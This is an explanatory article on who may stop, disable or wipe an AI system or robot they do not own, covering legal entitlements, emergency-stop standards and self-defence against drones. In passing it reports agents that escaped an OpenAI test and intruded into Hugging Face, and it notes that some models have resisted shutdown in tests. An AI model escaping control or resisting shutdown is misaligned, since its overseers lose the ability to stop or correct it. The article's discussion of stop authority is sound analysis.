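# Who should be entitled to shut down, wipe or disable an AI system they do not own

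## What it means to stop, disable or wipe someone else's AI system

Many people besides the owner can stop an AI system. A bystander can press the emergency button on a robot, the company that runs the model behind the robot can cut off the service, a regulator can order a shutdown, and an intruder who has broken into the network can send a shutdown command without permission. Stop authority is the recognised power to order or carry out such a halt, whoever owns the system. People disagree about who should hold this power and how far it should reach, since a request to wait delays the owner by a few seconds, while a deletion may destroy everything the system has stored.

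Legislators have only begun to write rules for stopping AI systems. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of the most capable models made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Weeks later Hugging Face, an AI platform, halted an intrusion by agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It did not know that the agents had escaped from a test at OpenAI. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that neither halt relied on a law made for stopping AI. The government used export controls, and Hugging Face used its own defences.

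For example, a shop might own a delivery robot that travels along the pavement. The robot has cameras and motors, but an AI model steers it. The shop rents the model from a provider, which runs it on its own servers. A separate program, on a server the shop rents from a cloud firm, sends the camera images to the model and turns the model's output into commands for the wheels. As the robot nears a crossing, four people who do not own it could halt it. A pedestrian could press the red button on its lid or stand in its way. An engineer at the provider could suspend the shop's account. A police officer could tell the shop's remote operator to halt it. An intruder with the shop's stolen password could send the same halt command as the operator, or a much more harmful one.

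Real delivery fleets already split control this way. In Philadelphia, Uber offers the delivery service and a separate company, Avride, operates the robots, according to 6abc's *Center City Philadelphia puts Uber's delivery bot to the test*.

### How much can be undone

The mildest thing any of the four can do is tell the robot to wait or move aside. This is a benign command, meaning its effects are harmless or easily reversed. Stopping the robot halts what it is doing now but leaves its data intact, so that someone can restart it. Disabling it leaves it unable to run until a person with the right access restores it. For example, the shop's staff might find it undamaged at the kerb but be unable to start it until the provider reopens the account. Wiping it deletes its software, its memory or the model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output) so that nobody can recover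 them from that copy. A wipe is the clearest example of a destructive command, one whose effects nobody can readily undo.

How severe each action is depends on circumstances as well as on the command. Wiping the robot sets the shop back an afternoon if it keeps a backup of the robot's street maps, but destroys months of work if it doesn't. Disabling is temporary only if the person with access is willing and able to restore the machine. If a maker locks a robot and then goes bankrupt, the robot may never run again, even though nobody has deleted anything.

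The term "kill switch" blurs these distinctions. It can refer to a button, a remote command or a legal order, and it suggests something final. Yet the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, provides for stopping and disabling AI systems while guarding against wiping them. Its measures include stopping a model from producing output, terminating access to it and shutting a system down. Perez notes that, of the proposals he examined, only this bill requires model weights and operating data to be preserved when the government orders a stop.

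A stop that is easy to reverse can still do harm while it lasts. Engineers call a halted system's condition a "safe state" if it endangers nobody, so a robot stopped on a tram line is not in a safe state. In December 2025, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled in San Francisco during a power cut and needed human help. The cars could all drive again afterwards, but the New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center reports that they slowed the emergency services.

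### Four meanings of "entitled"

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) showed that statements like "the pedestrian is entitled to halt the robot" conflate several different legal relations. The four that matter here are a permission, a claim, a power and a duty.

The simplest kind of entitlement is a permission, which Hohfeld called a privilege. A pedestrian has permission to press the stop button on a shop's delivery robot if she has no duty to leave the robot alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) gives the example of a walker who has no duty to leave a shell lying on the beach. If the pedestrian has this permission, she wrongs nobody by pressing the button and is not liable for the late delivery. But her permission places no duty on anyone else, so the shop would not wrong her by buying a robot without a button, or one that steers round her.

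A person may be able to stop a robot without being entitled to. In October 2026 Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, stood in front of an Uber Eats robot in central Philadelphia, as she had for months to protest the displacement of human delivery workers. Officers asked her to let it finish its delivery, and when she repeatedly refused, they arrested her for disorderly conduct (PhillyVoice, *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months*, 2026). She says the First Amendment protects her protest and reportedly plans to contest the charge (Wilkins, *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot*, 2026), so a court may yet disagree with the officers.

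Her interference was almost entirely reversible, since the robot could continue as soon as she moved. The reason for stopping a robot evidently matters too. The New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center reports that a bystander in Jersey City stopped an Avride robot that appeared to be leaving the scene of a collision in which a cyclist was hurt. Probably few people would want that bystander arrested.

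A claim is different because it always comes with somebody else's duty. The pedestrian has a claim to a working stop control if the maker or the shop owes her one. Japanese law comes close to this. Since April 2023 it has allowed small delivery robots, no longer than 120 centimetres and no faster than 6 km/h, to use pavements, and it requires them to have an emergency stop button and display a registration number (Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department, *令和５年４月１日から人や物を運ぶロボットが公道を通行します*, 2023). People must be able to work the button easily from in front of the robot and from behind it, according to a summary of the rules by Japan's economy ministry (METI, *令和４年改正道路交通法（遠隔操作型小型車の交通方法等）の概要*). That placement is most useful to people on the pavement.

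Missouri's less demanding statute, reprinted by Counsel Stack, requires a delivery robot to have a system that lets it come to a controlled stop and some means of identifying its operator. The listed requirements do not specify who may trigger the stop. A stop key on a remote operator's screen would seem to satisfy them, leaving pedestrians without a stop button.

A power, in Hohfeld's sense, is the ability to change what other people must or may do. When a ship's captain orders a midshipman to scrub the deck, the midshipman acquires a new duty. The police officer's order to the shop's remote operator works the same way. In Japan, such an instruction is meant to make the remote operator correct a violation taking place in front of the officer, according to the Saitama Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作を行う者に対する指示の基準等*. Japanese police may also stop or move a robot themselves to prevent danger,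 and if the user breaks the law, a prefecture's public safety commission can suspend the robot's operation until the user has corrected the problem, according to METI. The difference between acting directly and giving an order grows with distance, because an officer can lift a robot off the road but can stop a model on a server abroad only if somebody there has to obey.

Lastly, someone entitled to stop a system may also be obliged to stop it, and then they are not free to leave it running. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a deployer (the person or organisation that puts a system to use) must suspend its use of a high-risk system when it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and the provider's duty to take corrective action can include disabling the system. Few people would give the pedestrian such a duty. The provider is a likelier candidate, because its engineers may see the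 same fault in a thousand robots at once.

### Whose system it is

The delivery robot has no single owner, although the words "someone else's AI system" suggest one. Even simple ownership is a bundle of separate rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a computer. Its owner has a permission to use it, a claim that others keep off it, powers to lend, sell or abandon it, and an immunity that prevents other people from altering her rights over it. All of these have limits. She may not use the computer to break into someone else's, and the state may be able to take it as evidence in a criminal case. Much of the argument about stop authority is about how wide such limits should be for AI systems.

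With the robot, different parties hold different parts of the bundle:

- The shop owns the hardware, meaning the body, the motors and the battery.
- It holds a licence for the software on board, which is a permission with conditions attached.
- The model weights belong to the provider and stay on the provider's servers.
- The hosted service is a contract, under which the shop has a claim to the model's output for as long as it pays and keeps to the terms.

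An engineer who suspends the shop's account stops the shop's robot without touching anything the shop owns. The shop may scrap the robot whenever it likes but has no right to delete the model. Whether someone counts as an outsider therefore depends on which layer they interfere with. The rule "only the owner may stop it" is harder to apply than it sounds, because the shop and the provider can each invoke it against the other.

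The company that the law treats as a system's provider can also differ from the one that has technical control of it. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes that system's provider. The company that trained the model then stops being the system's provider in law, even if it still runs the model. Perez observes that the duty to act can therefore pass to the party less able to stop the system.

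### Six places to halt a running agent

A model by itself only produces output. An instruction to cross the road moves nothing until the agent's program passes it to the wheels. That program is ordinary software, and ordinary measures such as revoking a password or closing an account will halt it. Perez starts from this distinction between model and program and identifies six places where someone can interrupt a running agent.

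| Where the halt falls | Who usually controls it | What it leaves running or undone |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already issued may still take effect |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | The program may retry, switch tools or find another route |
| The server that runs the agent's program | Deployer or cloud operator | The model still serves its other users, and the program can start again elsewhere |
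| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The program keeps running, with commands to its tools already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls cover buying chips, not operating them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects elsewhere remain, and the cut may corrupt the logs |

If the provider cuts off the delivery robot's model just after it has issued the instruction to cross, the robot may set out into the road with nothing to steer it. If the cloud firm shuts down the program's server, the robot's behaviour depends on whatever fallback its maker built in. Halting the system at any of the six places will not recall a message already sent to the customer or reverse a payment already taken. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes the same point, that "there's no single plug to pull", about powerful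 systems that run across many computers.

Perez does not present the six as a complete list. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a shared store of software components, and closing that channel would have been a seventh way to interrupt them. Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. He found none in force that covers the servers a deployment runs on, the processors or the power supply, and none that provides for a halt at several places at once.

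The pedestrian controls none of the six places, and her red button does not fit neatly among them. Its advantage over all six is that it cuts off the wheels directly, so the agent's program, which treats them as just another tool, cannot get them back by retrying or rerouting. Machine-safety standards build on this, defining an emergency stop as a control that a single human action triggers and that overrides all other functions. However, the button leaves the program, the account and the model running, and an agent that exists only as software has no such button for a bystander to press.

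The police officer is not much better placed. The officer can act directly only on the robot and must order others to do anything else. The intruder may control more of the six places than either of them, because the shop's password opens whatever the shop controls. Some models have also resisted shutdown in tests, so being entitled to stop a system does not guarantee that it will stop.

### Perez's four questions

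Perez argues that any arrangement for stopping a system has to settle four questions. What can be stopped, where, how quickly, and at what risk of collateral harm? Who may stop it, and against whose objection? What evidence is enough to justify a halt? And whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a halt? He argues that the familiar image of a switch covers only what is technically possible and hides the other questions.

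At the crossing, no one person does well on all four. The pedestrian can see a child step off the kerb, but she may not know whether the robot is safer halted on the crossing or clear of it. The provider's engineer can see error rates across every robot that uses the model, but not this street. The officer has recognised authority but probably knows little about how the robot works. The intruder has the same technical access as the shop but no authority. Perez thinks this mismatch is typical of agents: those with the legal authority to halt a system may lack the means, those best placed to notice the danger may have neither authority nor means, and those who profit from the system may not want to interrupt it.

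The answers to his questions can differ from one command to another. A stranger's shout is reason enough to make the robot wait at the kerb, where a mistake delays it by a few seconds, but it would be absurd to delete the shop's software for the same reason. Owners, providers, officials and bystanders disagree about the stops and lockouts that fall between these two cases.

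## The case for letting anyone present stop a machine

The first person to see that a machine is about to hurt someone is often neither its owner nor its operator. If a shop's delivery robot rolls towards a toddler, the shop's staff may be several streets away and its remote operator may be watching a different robot, while a pedestrian is within reach of it. There is no time to check who she is, because at 6 km/h, Japan's pavement limit, the robot would travel 50 metres in the half-minute she might need to log in.

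If she stops the robot for no good reason, a parcel usually arrives late, which is far less serious than the injury a child may suffer if she has good reason to stop it and cannot. Compensation will not undo that injury. The button does not let her drive the robot, read its data or delete its maps, so the argument supports a stop and nothing more severe. The argument gets weaker wherever stopping is itself dangerous.

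Perez's simplest example is the red button beside an escalator. Riders need no expertise to recognise the danger and no permission to press the button, and stopping the escalator generally makes them safer. People sometimes press such buttons needlessly or fail to press them in an emergency, but requiring a password would make the second problem worse.

### What happens when someone presses the button

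Engineers turned this reasoning into design rules for factory machinery. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), which usually goes by its number, ISO 13850, is the international standard for emergency stops. Suppose a conveyor has caught a worker's sleeve and a colleague runs to the nearest red button. Under the standard, this is what should happen:

1. The colleague presses the button once. That has to be enough, at any time.
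2. In every operating mode, the stop overrides everything except other protective functions, such as those that free trapped people or put out fires.
3. The machine halts without creating new hazards and without needing anything more from the colleague.
4. The stop latches, meaning that it stays in force until somebody resets it by hand. Until then, no start command has any effect on the conveyor.
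5. Somebody deliberately releases the button. This resets the stop but does not restart the conveyor, which needs a separate command.

The standard also requires designers to build the stop so that deciding to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". This clause is the most useful one for a stranger, who doesn't know how the machine works, because the designer has to make sure in advance that pressing the button is safe.

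Small details of the button serve the same purpose. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a guide from a manufacturer of emergency-stop switches, explains that the button should be red on a yellow background, with no words. Someone who cannot read a label might hesitate, and even someone who can will probably recognise the colours faster. The guide also quotes a requirement that the buttons be directly accessible to the operator "and others who could need to actuate them". The machine's instructions must require anyone releasing a button to inspect the machine first and find out why somebody pressed the button.

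By default the button stops the whole machine. Designers may divide a linked system into sections with separate buttons if stopping all of it would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. Separate buttons matter for fleets, because a pedestrian who sees one robot misbehave has a good case for stopping that robot but knows nothing about the rest.

Letting anyone present stop a machine does not excuse making it unsafe. ISO treats the emergency stop as an addition to guards and other protections, never a replacement for them. If a robot runs into people, its maker could not defend it by pointing out that they were free to press the stop button.

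### How abruptly the machine stops

An electrical standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop, which differ in what happens to the power.

A category 0 stop removes power immediately. Boston Dynamics' robotic arm for its four-legged robot Spot stops this way, so its joints go slack and the arm collapses, according to the *Spot Arm® Safety and Operations Manual* (2025). Some machines keep moving after the power is cut. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, part of the help pages for its industrial equipment, warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while it coasts to a halt.

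In a category 1 stop, the machine uses its own power to brake and loses that power afterwards. On robots with ABB's IRC5 controller, for example, the motors bring the robot to a standstill and the controller cuts their power after about one second, according to the manual's section *Protective stop and emergency stop*.

Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes a category 2 stop, in which a robot arm halts without leaving its planned path and its motors stay powered. The arm could hold a half-fitted part in place while a worker checks it, then continue from the same point.

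Only the first two are suitable for an emergency. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from a sensor manufacturer, rules out category 2 for shutting down a machine in case of danger, presumably because a live motor can still move. A "pause" button in an app may therefore look like an emergency stop without being one. If the button leaves the motors powered and the robot's own software in control of them, the pedestrian is relying on the system that alarmed her to keep the robot still.

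### Robots in public, and robots that fall over

Robot standards were developed mainly for workplaces. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, requires emergency stops but excludes service robots and consumer products to which the public has access. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, such as machines that fetch things around the home or carry people. Its revision extends to service robots in general, which should include more of the machines that people meet in shops and on pavements. Because these standards are written for designers, they can require a maker to fit a stop control but cannot give a passer-by permission to press it.

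The general rules on emergency stops also fit factories better than streets. IDEC quotes a recommendation to mount hand-operated buttons between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor, and a knee-high robot is too low for that. Pedestrians would be helped more by the rule that a machine with emergency stops on wireless or detachable controls must always have at least one available on the machine itself. Under that rule, a stop key on a remote operator's screen is not enough.

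Robots that have to balance are a harder problem, because they may fall over when they lose power. Spot with its arm weighs 40.5 kilograms. An emergency stop lowers its body on flat ground, but on a slope or stairs it may tip over, according to the manual. Stopping it could therefore put a person standing below in more danger. That conflicts with the two ISO requirements that matter most to bystanders: the stop should add no new hazard, and nobody should need to think through its effects before pressing it.

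Boston Dynamics makes the arm collapse because a stiff arm might flail, or its locked joints might keep the robot from settling, so that it took longer and travelled further before coming to rest. Spot's software also offers a gentler stop, in which the robot tries to halt and sit down before the motors lose power. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* encourages programmers to use it where possible because an abrupt cut makes the robot drop. But the robot can only sit down gently if its sensors and software still work, and a fault in one of them may be the reason for stopping it.

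Both problems are likely to be worse for a humanoid, which stands on two legs and has further to fall. In 2025 ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that balance actively. It should help in warehouses, but it again leaves out robots on the street because it covers only industrial ones. One possible compromise is a single button that signals the robot to kneel and starts a timer that cuts the power a moment later, whether or not it has knelt.

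The argument for letting anyone press the stop button depends on a stranger being able to do so safely without knowing anything about the machine. This is true of a wheeled delivery robot on level ground, which stays upright without power. Balancing robots do not defeat the argument, but a humanoid can fall when its power is cut. Until makers can build humanoids that stop as safely, a bystander near one may have to think about where it will land before pressing the button.

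### Separating the right to drive from the right to stop

Spot's software shows that an owner who worries about other people controlling a robot can still let them stop it.

To move Spot, a program must hold what Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* calls a lease. Only one program at a time can hold the lease for a given part of the robot, and Spot rejects movement commands from any other. But several other programs can act as stop controls at the same time, which Boston Dynamics' *Understanding Spot Programming* calls E-Stop endpoints. Any one of them can cut power to the motors, even if the driving program and all the other endpoints are set to continue.

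Each endpoint also has to confirm at regular intervals that the robot may run. If one fails to check in for too long, the motors lose power. The guide's example sets the limit at nine seconds. The limit has to be long enough that the robot doesn't stop whenever the network falters, but short enough that it doesn't walk around unsupervised. As with the conveyor, lifting a stop doesn't start the machine. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* says that when an endpoint lifts its stop, this only allows the motors to come on.

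DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*, written for users of the company's robot software, describes a set-up in which two separate programs must be in contact before Spot's motors can start. The robot runs only while every program involved allows it, so any one of them can stop it. A site's safety officer could therefore carry a tablet that can halt Spot at any moment but cannot make it move.

But the owner grants all these vetoes. Whoever configures the robot decides how many endpoints it has, and since version 3.3 of the software that number can be zero. The programming guide lists the E-Stop service as requiring a user's login. Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security White Paper* (2024) explains that the customer provides and controls the accounts, and it lists preventing unauthorised "operation or disruption" as a security objective. A stranger who stopped Spot over the network would be causing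 that kind of disruption.

A stranger who cannot log in to Spot's other control is left with a physical button at the rear of the robot, which cuts motor power, according to DroneDeploy. If the Spot has an arm, operators should assume, according to the manual, that the arm may swing 1.2 metres to the front or rear and 2 metres to either side during an abrupt stop. Anyone pressing the button is well inside that distance.

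This is less of a failing than it sounds, because Boston Dynamics prohibits using Spot Arm in homes and intends it for industrial sites or other restricted or controlled places, where trained operators supervise it and other people meet it only occasionally. The same design would be much harder to defend on a pavement. A second button on a pole or at a crossing might be safer there than one on the robot, but it would have to stop only the nearest machine.

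### What workers may do about their employer's machines

Employees often see a danger in machinery they do not own. The law has given them several rights, but most are weaker than the right to stop the machine themselves.

The mildest entitlement is the right to refuse dangerous work. *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980) concerned two maintenance workers in Ohio who refused to step onto a wire-mesh screen high above a factory floor, less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it and died. The US Supreme Court upheld a regulation that protects employees who refuse a task because they reasonably believe it could kill or seriously injure them and have no reasonable alternative. In Hohfeld's terms, this is a permission, not a power over the machine. The Court noted that workers could not use the regulation to make the employer fix the hazard or clear other people from the area, so the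 conveyor above the screen could have kept running.

Perez reports that US federal rules for chemical plants assign emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators", which leaves the employee who notices the danger with only the right to refuse. California went further after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, where staff had kept a unit running while they examined a leaking pipe. Its refinery rule requires employers to guarantee that any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and that the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

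An abrupt stop can be the most dangerous thing to do to a refinery, which is why California did not simply put a shutdown button on every wall. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive chemicals in check, and closing the wrong valve may cause the release it was meant to prevent. The person who smells gas has important information, but she may not know the right order for shutting things down.

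This suggests that, for machines in general, the more knowledge a safe stop requires, the stronger the case for letting strangers raise the alarm while someone trained carries out the stop. But ISO 13850 allows a single press to start a predetermined shutdown sequence, so the need for a sequence does not by itself rule out a button that anyone can press. If engineers can automate the sequence reliably, the person pressing the button does not need to understand the sequence. The refinery model makes most sense where the right sequence depends on judgement at the time.

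A right to recommend is also of little use if nobody responds. Many delivery robots carry a phone number or a registration number, so a pedestrian can already report a fault. But this would resemble California's rule only if someone with the authority to stop the robot answered in time. Robots usually move too fast for that to be realistic, so the button is better in the street.

### The kitchen fire

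Perez imagines an AI agent that controls a connected oven and lets it overheat. The only person in the kitchen is a child, who has no account and does not know how the system works. The child cannot stop the oven because the system requires permissions the child does not have, and the oven has no mechanical control.

Perez would legally require suppliers of physical equipment controlled by an agent to fit a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use to start a safe stop, without credentials or technical knowledge. The control should not be digital, and it should work independently of the agent. The duty falls on the equipment's supplier rather than the company that trained the model, which makes sense because only the supplier can put a switch on the equipment. Perez cites as precedents the escalator button, the passenger alarm on trains and the railway detonator, a small explosive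 charge placed on the track to warn a driver to stop.

The proposal would fill a gap in AI law. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can be interrupted with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but gives that power only to the human overseers the deployer assigns. Perez argues that AI rules have generally left out bystanders, whereas railway rules treat a passenger's alarm as enough reason to act.

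He also has some evidence that a law entitling bystanders to stop robots would achieve little if the robots had no stop button. He used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm from a public database, and looked at cases in which the system could in principle have been stopped but was not. Where the harm was physical, people had usually lacked the technical means to stop the system, not the legal authority. The database probably misses many near-accidents that somebody stopped in time, so it cannot show how often existing stop buttons work.

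An oven is an unusually easy case because turning off the heat almost never makes things worse. A stop button that any visitor could press on a ventilator would endanger the patient. ISO 13850 already exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and a law based on Perez's proposal would need a similar exemption. Perez accepts that the control can only help with hazards that someone present can interrupt. Switching off an oven, for example, will not put out a fire that has already spread to the curtains.

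A child given this power might press the button in play and ruin dinner. That seems a minor harm, and most households already accept the risk, because any child who can reach an ordinary oven's knob can turn it off. The connected oven took this ability away. Perez's duty is therefore fairly conservative, since it would stop makers from removing a kind of control that people in the room have always had.

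### When nobody is standing next to the system

One objection is that many AI agents have no physical location that matters. Suppose the shop also uses a software agent to chase unpaid bills. The agent runs on a rented server, and it starts sending dozens of threatening emails to a customer who owes nothing. Nobody is present in the way the pedestrian is present beside the robot. If "anyone present" came to mean anyone on the internet, any competitor or prankster could stop the shop's business.

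But presence matters only because someone beside a machine can see what it is doing and might be hurt by it. The customer meets both conditions, since she knew about the problem before the shop did and is the one receiving the threats. For a hosted agent, then, the nearest equivalent to a bystander is a person directly affected by what it does.

Her equivalent of the red button could be a link in every message the agent sends. One click would halt all the agent's dealings with her, and she would not need an account or have to explain why. The halt would last until a person at the shop had looked into it, just as an emergency stop stays engaged until someone resets it. Other customers would not be affected, just as a button on a long production line may stop only one section. Each link would work only for the person who received it, so strangers could not use it, and having the message would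 serve the same purpose as standing beside the robot.

California legislators considered a similar rule for companion chatbots in the PAUSE Act, which did not pass. If a user credibly expressed crisis twice within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. The user's words would have triggered the pause, so she would not have needed any authority over the system. However, Perez points out that the moderator would have worked for the operator, so the firm would still have decided whether to resume. He found that none of the thirteen companion-chatbot laws that twelve US states passed requires any stop mechanism.

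People affected by an AI agent can also block it from their own systems. A website's owner may block an agent that floods the site with requests, as Hugging Face did with the agents that broke into its systems. The owner needs authority only over the website, not over the agent. Like stepping out of a robot's way, blocking leaves the agent free to go elsewhere.

Stopping a system cannot reverse a payment already taken, so Perez proposes that the law require a delay before certain actions take effect. For example, a transfer could be held before it settles, or deleted files could be kept recoverable for a time. He would let an authorised person intervene during the delay. If the aim is to reproduce a bystander's ability to stop a machine, the person whose money or files are at stake should also be able to object.

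Some harms have no identifiable recipient. An agent might send a thousand people one slightly misleading message each, and none of them would see enough to raise the alarm. Like the refinery worker who notices a faint smell, they can report what they have seen, but somebody who can see the whole pattern has to decide whether to stop the agent.

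## The case for letting threatened people defend themselves

Suppose a delivery robot pins a pedestrian against a wall and keeps pushing, and it has no stop button within her reach. She might tip it over or pull out a cable, and it might need repairs before it can run again. Many people would let her do this because the robot is hurting her, even though they would not let every passer-by do it to someone else's machine.

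On this view, only someone whose body, property, privacy or computer is under threat may disable an AI system she does not own. She may do more than press a stop button, but the damage must be in proportion to the harm she fears. Lawyers call this self-help, because she protects her own interests without first asking a court or an official.

In *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones*, the legal scholars Michael Froomkin and Zak Colangelo (2015) examined how far US tort law, which governs compensation for private wrongs, allows self-help against robots. They ask, for example, whether a landowner may shoot down a trespassing drone and how hard someone may shove an office robot that rolls over her foot.

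### How much force a threat justifies

Froomkin and Colangelo would apply the ordinary rules of self-defence to robots. Because the law treats a robot as property, a defender usually has more freedom to act against it than against a person. For example, breaking a man's arm because he is standing on your foot would be outrageous, but breaking a robot's wheel for the same reason might not be.

Froomkin told General Electric in an interview that the right to defend oneself against a robot is a privilege. It protects the defender from a claim that the robot's owner could otherwise bring against her. In Hohfeld's terms, she may defend herself but has no claim to anyone's help.

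How much a threatened person may do to a robot depends on what it threatens. *Self-defense against overflying drones*, two scholars' summary for the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, explains that people have the most freedom when they fear for their own safety or someone else's. When only property is at stake, they generally may not cause, or risk causing, more harm than the property is worth.

Suppose a runaway robot is heading for a bicycle worth $1,000, and the bicycle's owner thinks there is a 50% chance that it will crush the bicycle. Her expected loss is $500. Tipping the robot over would be reasonable if the repair would probably cost $200, but smashing a $5,000 robot would not. Courts allow some margin for error, because she has to decide quickly and with poor information. They also ask whether she had a milder option, so damaging the robot would be hard to justify if she could have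 pressed a working stop button.

The defender must also consider the risk to other people. When someone shoots at a drone over a city, the bullet or the falling drone may hit a neighbour, so Froomkin and Colangelo think shooting there is unlikely to be reasonable unless the drone threatens somebody's safety or perhaps a uniquely valuable object. Even in open country, they would not excuse shooting a drone merely for crossing someone's land, because the drone is worth more than the tiny amount of damage the crossing does.

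Privacy is the hardest case because a drone that has filmed someone through a bedroom window will be gone before a court can act, and the person filmed cannot know what its operator will do with the footage. Froomkin and Colangelo conclude that people should have quite broad scope to defend their privacy, at least where the risk to others is small.

This is the most debatable part of their argument. If a harm is hard to value, that could justify caution as easily as force. Destroying the drone may not protect anyone's privacy, because the drone may already have sent the pictures to its operator.

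Ryan Calo, who studies robotics law at the University of Washington, takes a narrower view. In Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?*, he says a person would probably have to face a physical threat to herself, someone else or perhaps her property before she could safely destroy a drone. In Government Technology's *Robotics Law Expert Weighs in on Drone Regulations and Drunk Droning*, he says someone who takes a baseball bat to a drone outside her window could sue the operator for trespass, and the operator could sue her for the damage. Self-defence would excuse her if the drone flew at her face. The two sides therefore agree about physical attacks and differ mainly about drones that may be spying.

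### Why uncertainty widens the right

The defender keeps her privilege even if she was wrong about the danger, as long as her mistake was reasonable. The owner of a harmless robot then bears the loss. Such mistakes are likely to be common, because few people can tell by looking at an unfamiliar robot what it can do, whether it is recording or what it cost.

Froomkin and Colangelo regard this as a problem. They expect some people to be too willing to destroy robots, and they expect tort law to excuse many of them. They also point out that if the defender must weigh the robot's apparent value, makers could protect cheap robots by making them look expensive. As Froomkin puts it, "the fancier the drone looks, the less right you have to damage it".

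Their remedies aim to reduce the uncertainty:

- A ban on weaponised robots would remove one of the worst things people might reasonably fear.
- Lights and standard markings on every mobile robot would reveal its presence and whether it can record pictures, sound or wifi data.
- A unique number in a public registry would connect the robot to its owner, and flying robots would also carry a radio chip that people could read from a distance.

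In the comments on Schneier's *Drone Self-Defense and the Law* (2015), a reader quotes two further proposals from their paper. Operators would file flight plans before flying over private property, and the law would presume that a trespassing drone threatens privacy unless people can see that it is harmless.

Under these proposals, an owner who truthfully declares a robot harmless with a standard marking gets protection, because attacking the robot would then be presumed unreasonable. A false declaration would count as fraud or worse. Froomkin and Colangelo recognise that if enough owners lie, people will stop trusting the markings, and force against unfamiliar robots will become more reasonable again.

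Governments have since adopted parts of this. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now requires most drones to broadcast an identification number and their position, although the broadcast does not reveal whether a drone carries a camera. Japan's registration numbers for delivery robots help pedestrians complain to the right company instead of attacking the robot. But markings work better for hardware features, such as a robot's camera and top speed, than for AI, because a software update may change overnight how the robot behaves around children.

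### Two drones and a federal felony

American judges have reached opposite conclusions about shooting drones. In November 2014 Brett McBay's son shot down a home-built drone belonging to Eric Joe, whose parents lived next door. McBay believed the drone was spying on him. Joe told him it had no camera, according to Quartz's *Shooting down drones in the US will cost you, rules court*. Joe also produced location data that placed the drone above his parents' walnut orchard, according to BBC's *Court decides wrangle over shot-down drone*.

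A California small claims court awarded Joe $850, finding that McBay had acted unreasonably in shooting the drone "regardless of whether it was over his property or not" (Fortune, 2015). Under Froomkin and Colangelo's analysis, the drone's location should matter a great deal. If the drone never crossed the boundary, McBay probably had no intrusion to defend against. If it did, the court would have had to ask whether he reasonably believed it was spying and whether the shot endangered anyone.

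In 2015, William Merideth shot down John David Boggs's drone with a shotgun in Kentucky. A state judge dismissed the criminal charges and said Merideth had a right to shoot, according to Fortune (2016). Boggs then sued in federal court for $1,500. He also asked the court to declare that his drone was an aircraft in US airspace and that property owners may not shoot at drones there, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge tosses suit against property owner who shot down hovering drone*.

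That ruling might have settled a good deal, but in 2017 the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky dismissed the suit, *Boggs v. Merideth*, for lack of jurisdiction. The judge saw it as an ordinary tort claim for the state courts and did not rule on its substance, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *Boggs v. Merideth Crashes On Lack of Jurisdiction*. Merideth himself told Reuters that he hoped laws would protect drone owners as well as homeowners.

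Federal criminal law makes shooting a drone riskier still. The FAA classes drones as aircraft, and wilfully destroying or disabling an aircraft is a felony, so a careful shot that breaks one rotor is legally no safer than one that destroys the drone. Fortune noted in June 2015 that the FAA had yet to charge anyone for shooting one down. Still, a landowner would be unwise to rely on a state judge's view that he had a right to shoot.

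Delivery robots on the ground do not have this special protection. A pedestrian who tips one over to free herself is subject only to the ordinary law on property damage, which recognises self-defence.

### Traffic cones and the difference between defence and protest

In the summer of 2023 a San Francisco activist group, Safe Street Rebel, began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars operated by Waymo and Cruise. Each car would stop, flash its hazard lights and stay there until somebody removed the cone. The group complained that the cars filmed the streets and blocked buses and fire engines. State regulators were about to decide whether to let both companies expand.

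A cone is a mild way to disable a car. It breaks nothing, anyone can remove it, and the activists checked for passengers first. But self-defense must be proportionate and must also avert a threat, and the activists stopped cars that were not about to hurt them or anyone else nearby. A stranded robotaxi may also block the vehicles behind it, which was one of the group's complaints.

The same cone could be used in defence. Suppose a robotaxi is creeping towards a cyclist who has fallen in the road, and a bystander puts a cone on its bonnet to stop it. She targets that particular car because of what it is about to do.

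Carolyn Marvin was also protesting rather than defending herself when she blocked delivery robots in Philadelphia, since the robot she faced was not about to hurt anyone. Losing work to a machine is a real harm, and she or the cone-placers may well have been right, but their case has to rest on free speech or civil disobedience. If a general objection to a technology counted as a threat, anyone who disliked robotaxis could disable them, and the right would no longer belong only to threatened people. People who think robotaxis are dangerous in general can complain to the police and regulators, who have their own powers over the cars.

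### Blocking an agent and striking back at it

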